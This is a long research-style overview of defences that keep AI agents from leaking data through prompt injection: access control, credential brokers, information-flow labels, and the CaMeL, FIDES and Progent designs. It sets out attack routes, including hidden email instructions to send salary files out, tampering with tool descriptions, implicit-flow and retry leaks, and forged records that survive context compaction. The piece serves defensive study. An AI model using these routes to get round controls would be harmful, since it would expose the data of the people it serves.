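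Many systems rank passages first and check permissions afterwards. If such a system takes the six best matches and discards three forbidden ones, the model gets only three passages, even if the seventh-best match contained the answer and the employee was allowed to read it. Any component that handled the results before the check, such as a model that reorders them, has also read forbidden text. Liu and colleagues, who surveyed 118 defences for retrieval systems, cite a study in which checking permissions after ranking exposed unauthorised passages in 86.1% of queries. That figure measures what was retrieved, not how often answers leaked it.

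Checking permissions first can slow searches or require more storage. With one shared index, the software may have to search through many forbidden entries to find enough permitted ones. A separate index for each role avoids this but duplicates passages that several roles can read. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) gives a toy example with 10,000 entries and three roles, in which separate indexes take 1.5 times the storage. *HONEYBEE* (2025) seeks a compromise by dividing the documents to make searches fast within a fixed storage limit while maintaining a minimum accuracy.

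A low leak count doesn't prove that a permission check works. *MemArena* (2026) tested memory assistants on 73 questions from people who should not have received the answers. The assistants often withheld a protected fact only because they had not found it. In one system, the search left the relevant conversation out of its top ten results for 76.7% of the questions. A better search engine would probably have made that system leak more.

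### Whose rights the agent uses

Filtering the search does little if the agent can open the same files another way. The storage system therefore needs its own access check, and the result of that check depends on which account the agent uses.

With a shared service account, the application signs in as itself, usually with enough access to serve every user. The storage system cannot distinguish a trainee's request from the chief executive's, so access control depends entirely on the application's code. With delegated rights, the employee signs in and the application receives a token that represents them, so the storage system blocks anything the employee could not open. This is much safer, but an employee's rights are usually far wider than one task requires.

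Instead of borrowing a user's account, an agent can have its own identity, with narrower rights and a record of the person it is acting for. In its guidance on connecting agents to its cloud, AWS recommends assuming that an agent could use any permission it holds. An administrator may have permission to delete every file because the company trusts them to know which ones matter. An agent that uses the administrator's account gets the same permission without that judgement.

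AWS lets developers narrow an agent's role for each tool by adding a session policy. The agent receives only the rights that appear in both:

*effective rights = role's rights ∩ session policy's rights*

A session policy can limit a role's permissions but cannot add to them. If the role can read and delete files in three folders, and the session policy allows only reading in one, the agent can only read the files in that folder.

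This holds only while the agent has no other credentials. Agents often reach cloud services through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. AWS warns that an agent with a command line can bypass that server and call the services directly. Limits attached to the credentials still apply, but the server's checks do not. Default settings can also grant too much access. Researchers at Unit 42 found that AWS's starter toolkit for agents automatically created roles with broad privileges across the customer's account.

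### Rows, columns and masked fields

Databases need finer limits than file stores, because one table may contain records about every customer. With row-level security, the database adds a condition to each query, so a request for all contracts returns only those in the employee's region, however the model words it. A column limit withholds a whole field, such as bank details. Masking returns an altered value, such as the last four digits of an account number, which let the assistant tell two accounts apart without seeing either number in full.

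Liu and colleagues cite a test in which row-level security cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. If both rates come from 1,000 queries, leaks fell from two to none, and two leaks are too few to measure the benefit. The better reason to trust row-level security is that the database applies its access rule to every query.

The software should check the user's permissions before the query runs. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) describes three checks: whether the user may access the person or project they asked about, whether they may use that business area's data, and which fields to hide. It adds that the first check must come before the assistant offers a choice of possible matches. If an employee asks about "Falcon" and the assistant replies, "Do you mean the product or the planned acquisition?", it has revealed the acquisition before running any query.

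Some companies keep a separate masked copy of their data for each role. Kelly Herrell, chief executive of Nol8, argues in Help Net Security's *What to do first when you get 90 days to secure AI* that these copies multiply with every new role and agent. He would instead remove sensitive fields as the data passes to the agent, which is the kind of product Nol8 sells. He also wants the software to identify those fields by their contents rather than by a label. This should work well for account numbers, which have a recognisable form, but less well for confidential prices, which look much like any other price.

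Data minimisation applies the same idea to each task. To compare the supplier's offer with last year's contract, the assistant needs two prices, two dates and the currency. It doesn't need the signatories or the bank details, even though the employee is allowed to see them. Supplying only the five fields it needs limits what a hijacking or an accident can expose. But, as with the GitLab agent, somebody has to know which fields the task needs before it begins.

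### Credentials that expire with the task

Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* proposes a broker as the remedy for standing access. The broker is a service that holds the company's long-lived credentials so that the agent never has them. In Hartman's example, an agent reads performance figures from AWS, queries a database, opens a ticket and notifies staff. Such an agent would ordinarily hold credentials for all four services at once.

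With the broker, the agent identifies itself and describes what it needs. One part of the broker decides whether to approve the request but has no access to credentials. Another part, which cannot approve requests, issues the agent a token that lets it read only performance figures and expires after 60 seconds. The agent must then make a new request for the database. A person has to approve riskier requests.

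Hartman says that an attacker who hijacks the agent after the first step gets one read-only token and cannot move on to the other services. That is convincing if the attacker steals the token and leaves, but less so for a prompt injection, because the hijacked agent is still running and can request the next token from the broker. Querying the database is part of the agent's normal job, so the request might look routine. The broker design includes other defences, such as decoy credentials that raise an alarm when an agent tries to use one. The design is still an early draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's standards body.

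### How far the argument goes

Shashanka's claim is hard to refute because it is close to a tautology. Text has to enter a model's context before the model can reveal it. Unlike any model-level control, an outside check that always keeps a file out of the context reduces the chance that the model will leak that file to zero, however badly the model behaves and however clever the attack.

But the claim is only about confidentiality. An assistant that cannot read the board papers can still delete the draft contract or give the employee bad advice. Limits on write access would prevent the deletion, but the assistant needs no special access to give bad advice.

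The data must also be absent from everything the model can draw on. A second copy of the board paper may be in an open folder, and if the company trained the model on its own documents, some of the contents may be in the weights. The employee may also be able to work out a secret from records they are allowed to see.

Finally, the check must cover every way the model can reach the data, because the guarantee fails if even one tool reads files without the check. The permissions must also be correct, and those on the payroll folder were wrong.

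Even a perfect access check leaves exposed the files that the task needs. The supplier's offer and the draft contract must be in the context, and a hijacked assistant can send the draft to a competitor. Of the 118 studies that Liu and colleagues surveyed, only 16 considered a threat from an authorised user. People who prioritise protecting the model can accept that access limits protect the files the assistant can't read, and still rightly object that these limits don't protect the files it is using. However, a successful attack does less damage when it can reach one contract than when it can reach all the company's files.

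### Leaks that remain

A search index stores copies of file permissions, which go out of date when the originals change. If the index updates its copies every Sunday and a manager removes an employee from a project on Monday, the assistant can quote the project's files to that employee for another six days unless it checks the current permissions before a passage enters the context.

Deletion can be incomplete too. Liu and colleagues describe research in which an index marked embeddings as deleted but kept them until someone rebuilt the index. An attacker with access to the index itself could partly reconstruct the original text from those embeddings.

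Permissions also depend on the accuracy of the labels they use. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) used fixed code to decide which documents a system could retrieve, and the code applied its policy correctly. But when a language model supplied the labels, agreement with the correct access lists fell as low as 23%. Repeating the labelling changed between 13 and 124 of 2,520 decisions. In tests based on HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, the most accurate setup still permitted 11 of 20 prohibited disclosures.

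An assistant with shared memory can also learn something in one conversation and reveal it in another with different people. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Sibo Liu, 2026) proposes software that records who was present when the assistant learned each fact. The fact can enter a later context only if everyone then present is on that list. The list for a summary that draws on two conversations includes only the people who were in both. If the software cannot trace a summary's sources, it doesn't create the summary, and if it cannot identify everyone present, it admits only public facts.

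Sibo Liu tested this on 10,000 synthetic conversation histories. With permissions enforced, no forbidden fact appeared in any of 200,000 contexts, while a search without permissions put forbidden facts in 82% of its contexts. This mainly confirms that the code worked as designed. A more informative result is that the restricted search found more of the facts people were entitled to, raising the share among its top five results by 0.30, because forbidden facts no longer took up places. The histories deliberately included similar facts about other people, so the gain may be smaller in ordinary use.

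The design depends on correct identities, complete records of where facts came from, and a check on every path. It also gives the owner access to everything when they are alone with the assistant. If the owner then asks for a summary of an email containing injected instructions, those instructions could reach the whole memory. Liu leaves defence against prompt injection out of scope.

Finally, a file the model is allowed to read may contain credentials for files it is not. Herrell gives the example of support tickets into which staff have pasted error logs containing a working password. Finding the password used to take time and some knowledge of where to look, but an agent can find it almost at once. An employee's permission to read old tickets then becomes, in effect, permission to use whatever the password opens. Credentials that expire quickly help, because a password in last year's ticket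 will no longer work.

### Access control that weighs risk

An ordinary permission allows or denies access regardless of what happened earlier in the task. In 2004, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed that access decisions explicitly account for risk. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents. Its system adds up measures of risk as a task proceeds and intervenes when the total becomes unusual.

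RATION first groups past requests into categories, such as scheduling meetings. For each category, it records which tools the agent used, how many calls it made, how many of them changed data or contacted someone, and how much text it processed. It normally sets the threshold for each of these amounts at the 95th percentile of past tasks. When a new request arrives, a language model chooses the category and extracts any limits the user stated, such as the recipient of an email. Ordinary code then checks every tool call and blocks any that break a stated limit or use a tool outside the category's list. If the agent only exceeds a threshold, the code prompts it to reconsider and raises the threshold by half.

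The team ran four public benchmarks of indirect prompt injection, using GPT-5.4 for DTap and GPT-4.1 for the rest.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, RATION | User's task completed under attack, no defence | User's task completed under attack, RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
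| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |

Tool Filter, a cruder defence that restricts the agent's tools, shows that too tight a limit can prevent the agent from doing its work. On DTap, it reduced the attack success rate to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of its tasks. On AgentDyn, it stopped every attack, but the agent completed none of its tasks.

RATION avoids most of that drawback, but still lets through about one attack in six on DTap, the hardest of the four benchmarks. Du and colleagues chose the models partly because attacks on them still worked, so the drop in successful attacks might be smaller with a more resistant model. They also tested RATION with no attacker, in a setting where a missing web page could lead the agent to probe addresses that nobody had asked it to visit. RATION reduced the share of unsafe runs from 83.3% without a defence to zero.

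Most of the protection came from ordinary limits rather than the thresholds. In DTap's telecom tasks, users' stated limits cut successful attacks from 42.3% to 14.7%, and the list of allowed tools cut them to 6.4%. The thresholds made no further difference to attacks there. On AgentDyn, the thresholds reduced successful attacks from 5.9% to 1.4%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%.

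Attackers who knew how RATION worked did better. Two automated methods succeeded in 12.0% and 15.7% of the telecom tests, mainly by tampering with the tool descriptions given to the agent. Restoring trusted descriptions before each run reduced both rates to 1.2%. However, the thresholds are based on the number of calls and the amount of text, not on how sensitive the text is, so an agent that reads one confidential file and emails it to an approved recipient might stay well below all of them.

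## The case for controlling where data can go

Restricting what an agent can read cannot protect the files its task requires, such as the supplier's offer and the contract draft. People who favour controlling data flow would let the agent read those files and use ordinary code that the model cannot alter to decide where the data may go.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The simplest control of this kind limits what one agent may combine. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could control, and a way to communicate externally together. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, look up a secret and send it out. If any one is missing, this attack fails. But Willison also observed that accessing private data is one of the most common reasons to give a model tools.

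Four months later, Meta published a similar rule in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which introduces it with an imaginary Email-Bot that reads new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies, much like the office assistant. Under the rule, as reprinted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

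Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, because "change state" also covers an assistant that deletes the contract draft without leaking anything. The rule aims only to prevent the worst consequences. For example, an agent that reads strangers' text and can send mail, but has no private data, can still send nonsense to customers.

Removing any one of the three properties costs the office assistant something.

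| Property removed | What the assistant can still do | What the employee loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Summarise the supplier's email and send the summary | The comparison with the company's draft |
| Untrusted content | Compare internal documents and send the result | Anything the supplier wrote, including internal mail that quotes it |
| Sending and changing things | Read both documents and show the comparison on screen | Automatic sending, saved files and calendar entries |

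For this request, the last option is the least inconvenient, because the employee can paste the comparison into an email. It works only if the software also strips outside links and images from the reply. The inconvenience grows with the volume of work. An assistant that handles 200 supplier emails a day is of little use if someone has to send every answer by hand. Splitting the work between two sessions helps only if no untrusted content, including summaries of it, passes between them.

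The rule also blocks harmless actions. Once the assistant has read one outside email, it cannot tell a colleague that a meeting has moved, even if nothing in the email affected that message. To block only harmful messages, the software has to track which data influenced which action.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control tracks data by labelling it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the method to Denning's 1976 work. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft worked out how to apply it to agents.

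Each piece of data has two labels. The secrecy label lists the people who may read it, and the trust label records whether it comes from a source that an attacker could have tampered with. When software or a model combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

*readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)*

*trust(x and y) = trusted if x and y are both trusted, otherwise untrusted*

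If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Computer scientists call a set of labels ordered by strictness a lattice. They call the operation that combines labels a join, written ⊔. With T for trusted and U for untrusted, the trust rule becomes T ⊔ U = U. A join never makes a label less strict. Because nobody can tell exactly which passages influenced a model's output, the software labels the output with the join of all the labels in the context.

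Code then makes two checks before a tool call runs. The trust check refuses a consequential action, such as sending mail, if the choice of action or any of its details depends on untrusted data. The reader check refuses to send a message unless every recipient is allowed to read everything that went into it:

*recipients ⊆ readers(message)*

### An outside email and a salary file

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to look through their mail for questions about pay and send the payroll manager a note about their salary. The request is trusted and contains no secrets. The salary file is trusted too, but only the employee and the payroll manager may read it. The search finds an untrusted email from a stranger, which anyone may read. It contains a hidden instruction to send the salary file to an outside address.

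| What is in the context | Trust | Readers | Message to the payroll manager | Message to the outside address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Trusted | Anyone | Allowed | Allowed |
| Request, salary file | Trusted | Employee, payroll manager | Allowed | Refused by the reader check |
| Request, outside email | Untrusted | Anyone | Refused by the trust check | Refused by the trust check |
| Request, salary file, outside email | Untrusted | Employee, payroll manager | Refused by the trust check | Refused by both checks |

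With all three in the context, the code blocks the message to the stranger without having to recognise an attack, so the wording of the hidden line makes no difference. But it also blocks the note the employee asked for, because the software records only that an untrusted email was in the context when the model generated the request to send something.

A developer could use only one of the checks. Costa and colleagues point out that the reader check alone does not stop an injection, but it limits the damage. The stranger might get the assistant to send the payroll manager a misleading note, but could not get the salary file. The trust check alone would let the assistant send the salary file to an outsider, but only when nothing untrusted had influenced the decision, so the developer can assume the employee intended it.

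### Deliberate release

Sometimes data has to go to someone its label excludes. The employee may want to send proof of salary to a mortgage lender. Removing a secrecy restriction on purpose is called declassification, and accepting untrusted data as trusted is called endorsement. If the model could do either on its own, a hijacked model could release everything, so a rule or a person outside the model has to decide.

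Costa and colleagues propose a rule based on how much information an answer can hold. A yes or no holds one bit, a choice from a short list holds a little more, and free text has no fixed limit. Their software records each answer's type in the answer's label. A policy can then let the assistant act on a yes or no from an untrusted email but not on a sentence from the same email, because one bit is too short to contain an instruction.

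The limit applies to each answer separately, though, so twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to convey a six-digit salary. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object that when such a system lets a value through, a reviewer cannot tell an intended release from a leak. They prefer an explicit command for each endorsement, which a reviewer can find in the code.

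### Six designs for agents

Labels stop the wrong message from being sent, but a simple agent that uses them couldn't send anything after reading its first outside email. The next step is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six designs, each of which makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

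| Design | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent cannot use anything it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | An injection can still change the content of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, say, a yes or no | A malicious document can still get itself misclassified |
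| Dual LLM | A planning model handles named variables, and a model without tools reads what is in them | An injection can change the value of a variable |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a whole program that calls tools and the reading model | An injection can change the text that the program sends |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The prompt can still affect the action the model chose from it |

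Unlike the others, context minimisation guards against a malicious prompt that the user writes or pastes in. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to win a large discount. The model turns the request into a database search, and the software deletes the request before the model sees the results and replies.

For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider planning in advance, using the dual LLM design, and having the model write a program. These designs protect the choice of action, but a planted instruction can still corrupt the text of a message the user asked for.

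### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines a written program with labels. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes CaMeL's parts. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

For the office assistant's original request, the program might look like this:

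```
offer   = search_mail("supplier contract")
draft   = open_file("contract draft")
summary = ask_quarantined("Compare the offer with the draft", offer, draft)
send_email(manager, summary)
```

The planning model writes all four lines before the system reads any email. If the search picks up the stranger's email, the hidden line reaches only the quarantined model, which can write a misleading summary but cannot search for the board papers or change the recipient. The planning model never sees the summary. It refers to the summary by name, and the interpreter fills in the text when it sends the email.

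The split alone cannot keep secrets when the plan itself sends a message to an outsider. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an agent that uses private notes to answer an email. An injection in the email makes the quarantined model quote the notes in its answer, and the program sends the answer to the attacker as planned. To prevent this, the interpreter labels the notes as private, along with anything the quarantined model writes after reading them, and a check stops the program from sending the answer out.

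CaMeL's interpreter therefore records, for every value, which sources it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that examines the call and these records, then allows or denies the call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox that permits email in general. An injection can get through such a sandbox with a plausible-looking message because the sandbox does not track where the text came from.

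Running on OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection succeeded within the class of attacks it was built to stop (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*). CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so at a fixed price per token the bill would nearly triple. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and also found that those that control an agent's actions needed up to three times the computation or refused complex tasks early.

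A loss of seven percentage points is modest, but it is an average over tasks where the user usually says what they want. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks when its policy checks were turned on. A request such as "do what Priya asks in her last email" is even harder, because the planning model has to write the program without reading the email.

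### FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is designed to recover some of this flexibility by hiding only what is necessary from the planning model. The model works step by step, like an ordinary agent, and receives every tool result whose label is no stricter than the label on the model's current context. When part of a result, such as the body of an outside email, has a stricter label, the software stores that part in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.

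The planning model can then pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or query a quarantined model about the contents and receive the answer in a new variable. It can also open the variable, which adds the contents to its context and makes the context's label stricter, so the code may block later actions.

Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a request to check three emails for a meeting invitation and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model first answers yes or no: is there an invitation? The planning model reads that answer, so it sees only one bit of untrusted data. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without reading. An attacker can still put a false meeting in the calendar, but cannot get the assistant to do anything else.

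The team tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Injections succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off, and never with the checks on. However, the team had labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but getting the labels right is the harder part of the problem.

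The checks also prevented much legitimate work. These are the percentages of tasks completed with no attacker present:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks. That is the right comparison for someone who has already decided to enforce labels. The comparison with no checks matters more to someone still deciding. The simple average of task completion over the four settings falls from about 84% without checks to 50% with them.

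Part of the loss is intended. More than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks require the agent to decide what to do from what it reads, and in many banking tasks the agent must open a file and follow the instructions inside, which the checks forbid. The rest comes from the model's mistakes, such as confusing one variable with another. A better model makes fewer of them. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16%.

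One task that FIDES completed shows that a trust label doesn't guarantee a good decision. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large amount, decided that it was suspicious and changed the password without reading the transaction's untrusted subject line. The software correctly allowed the change because the decision depended only on trusted data, even though the decision was poor.

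### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) restricts tool calls without tracking data. It checks each call against a list of rules about tools and their arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule might allow the assistant to send email, but only to the manager.

The rules have to suit the task, so a language model writes them from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. It can also propose changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks the agent to post a summary of recent mail on Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting messages. When the agent learns Alice's Slack name, the model proposes allowing messages only to her. One of the recent emails contains an injected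 instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker.

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all hold at once, compares each proposal with the rules in force. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that rules *P* allow, new rules *P′* take effect automatically only when

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

Limiting messages to Alice passes this test, but adding the Slack tools fails it and therefore needs approval, as would permission to email the attacker. The injection may fool the model that writes the rules, but it cannot loosen them without approval.

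Progent reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on another benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%, with little effect on the tasks completed. In these tests, Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by approving every request to widen the rules. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the low rates reflect how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. The rules it wrote before the agent had read anything alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the original rules and every request to widen them, no attack succeeded.

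Progent has less overhead than label tracking because it checks less. In the Slack example, the rules fix the recipient but not the text of the message, so a hijacked agent could put a salary in a message to Alice, which a reader label would catch. Shi and colleagues also exclude from Progent's scope attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a web page that leads a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product.

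Progent also works well with model-level protection. Attacks on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Narisetty and colleagues caution that researchers have mostly tested such systems against fixed sets of attacks, although Progent remained effective in their own small adaptive test.

### When the labels are wrong

Every later check depends on the labels that data receives when it enters the system. Most designs treat whatever the user types as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues note that this fails when someone tricks a user into pasting an attacker's text. They also report that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

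Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer and would follow Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny access by default, but the checks would block more legitimate work. Software can also base some labels on facts an attacker does not control. For example, Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address.

Secrecy labels are harder to get right, because a company would usually copy them from its file permissions, including any mistakes. The reader check would then let the assistant send the misfiled payroll spreadsheet to anyone in the company. The Privacy Conductor tests showed that having a model assign the labels is not a safe substitute.

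### Leaks through what the agent does

An agent can reveal a secret without sending any of the text that contains it. For example, the employee might ask the assistant to book the largest meeting room if more than fifty redundancies are planned. The booking would then reveal that to anyone who can see the room's calendar. Labels follow the text of the redundancy plan, so they would not carry over to the booking, which contains none of that text.

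Computer scientists call a guarantee against such leaks non-interference, meaning that changing the secret changes nothing an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues chose not to enforce it because the assistant could then take almost no action visible to outsiders after reading confidential data. FIDES blocks only direct copying of secret data, which they consider enough to stop most practical injection attacks.

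CaMeL is designed to cover choices that depend on secret data, but Garby and colleagues found a gap. Its interpreter blocks a program that sends an email only if an account balance is above some threshold, because the decision to send depends on the secret balance. But suppose the program first sets a public variable, "rich", to true, and changes it to false only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so the interpreter never marks "rich" as secret. The program can then send an email if "rich" is true, which reveals that the balance is high.

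CaMeL can also leak secrets through retries. Whether its checks block or allow a program can reveal one bit about a secret. CaMeL's label tracking doesn't cover the part that reruns failed programs, so repeated runs could leak the whole secret one bit at a time.

These leaks are much harder to exploit than an ordinary injection, because CaMeL's planning model writes the program without reading the attacker's text. To reduce them, *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends replacing Python with a simpler language that is easier to analyse. Garby and colleagues designed such a language, with computer-checked proofs that its labels cover choices as well as copied text. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off. This suggests that much of CaMeL's loss on those tasks comes from its particular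 design, although the developers ran the test themselves and covered only one kind of work.

### Rules from a model and approval from a person

Someone has to write the rules that the code enforces. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write Progent's rules by hand, and that an injection in a tool result could cause the model that updates the rules to loosen them.

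Shi and colleagues use two safeguards against loosening the rules. Without seeing the tool result, the model first decides whether the rules need to change, so an injection cannot influence that decision. If the model then proposes looser rules, the solver detects this and asks for approval. Neither safeguard helps if the original rules are too loose because the user's request was vague.

Approval can fail too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. Progent reduces the number of decisions people have to make, and only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. Fewer requests leave more time to read each one, but a request to add an email tool can look the same whether it comes from Alice's task list or from an attacker.

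### Permissions lost in a summary

When a long conversation fills the model's context, the software has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that compaction can defeat rules derived from the user's request. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the software inserted the summary as a user message. A system such as Progent then treats it as the user's own words, including anything the summary kept from an attacker's document.

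In one test, the user had stated which account should receive the rent. An attacker's notice listed a different account as ordinary data, with no instruction to the model. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Rules derived from the user's messages never allowed payment to the attacker's account, but rules derived from the summary allowed it in 91% of cases when one model wrote the rules and 59% when another did.

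Progent's own software writes its rules once per session, which would avoid this problem. But rules fixed at the first request let the agent complete only 12% of later tasks, compared with 68% when Fei and colleagues derived new rules for each request. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the same difficulty when a user gives an agent one task after another. Clearing the context before writing new rules is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned.

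A better summary cannot fully solve the problem. Leading models usually flagged injected instructions in their summaries but rarely flagged a false account number, which looks like any other account number. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that sees only text and not who wrote it. If *p*<sub>L</sub> is the chance that it accepts a value from a legitimate record, and *p*<sub>A</sub> the chance that it accepts one from an attacker's record, then

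*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how distinguishable the two kinds of text are, from 0 for identical to 1 for never alike. If TV is 0.1, a system that accepts 90% of genuine records must also accept at least 80% of forged ones.

Their remedy is to have the agent read the summary while the rule-writing model receives only the user's messages. The software marks each message with a cryptographic code on arrival and copies it unchanged through each compaction. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the software blocks all actions. The design stopped every action the attacker attempted in 40 attacked runs, and it withstood eight attacks designed to defeat it. It cannot help when the user asks the agent to pay whatever account is on the invoice. In that case, the software has to authenticate the invoice's source.

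### Where products stand

Agent products have adopted coarser forms of this approach more visibly than they have adopted label tracking. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, can run tool calls in separate containers with limited access to files, but users have to turn this on, according to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*. Sophos also describes nono, a tool that makes the operating system block an agent's access to sensitive paths. AWS's "security box" is closer to Progent.

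FIDES is the label-based system closest to ordinary use. Its code is published, and Narisetty and colleagues mention a deployed form. Shi and colleagues have connected Progent to LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and OpenHands, which developers use to build and run agents, and attacks succeeded about 1% of the time in all three. These were research tests, and the version of Progent that needs no changes to the agent cannot check the agent's built-in tools.

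Willison reported in 2026 that Anthropic had made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans. The product therefore relies by default on a classifier's judgement rather than on fixed rules about where data may go. OpenAI has added a filter to Codex to address the problem with summaries, but when Fei and colleagues built their own version of it, forged records still got through via files the agent could write.

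## Whether a low failure rate is enough

A classifier such as the one in auto mode makes an attack on the office assistant less likely to succeed, while a limit on what the assistant can read or send reduces the damage if one does. Expected loss is the chance of success multiplied by the damage, so a company can reduce its risk either way. But developers often report the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and an attacker whose first email fails can send another.

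### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in the others. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, an attacker has about a 10% chance of success within ten attempts and a 63% chance within a hundred.

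When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published success rates for one, ten and a hundred attempts, so the formula can be checked against them. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) gives the figures for Opus 4.5 and four other models. The table compares these figures with the formula's predictions from each model's single-attempt rate.

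| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts, predicted | Ten attempts, reported | 100 attempts, predicted | 100 attempts, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 53% | 41.9% | Over 99% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 58% | 51.1% | Over 99% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 74% | 58.2% | Over 99% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 74% | 60.7% | Over 99% | 92.0% |

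Published accounts disagree about what this test was. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* and Narisetty and colleagues both attribute the Opus 4.5 figures to attacks in coding environments by Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack tool. But Anthropic's system card lists the measurements at one, ten and a hundred attempts under a different Gray Swan test, the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which covers agents that use tools. Shade's coding attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded much less often, 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200.

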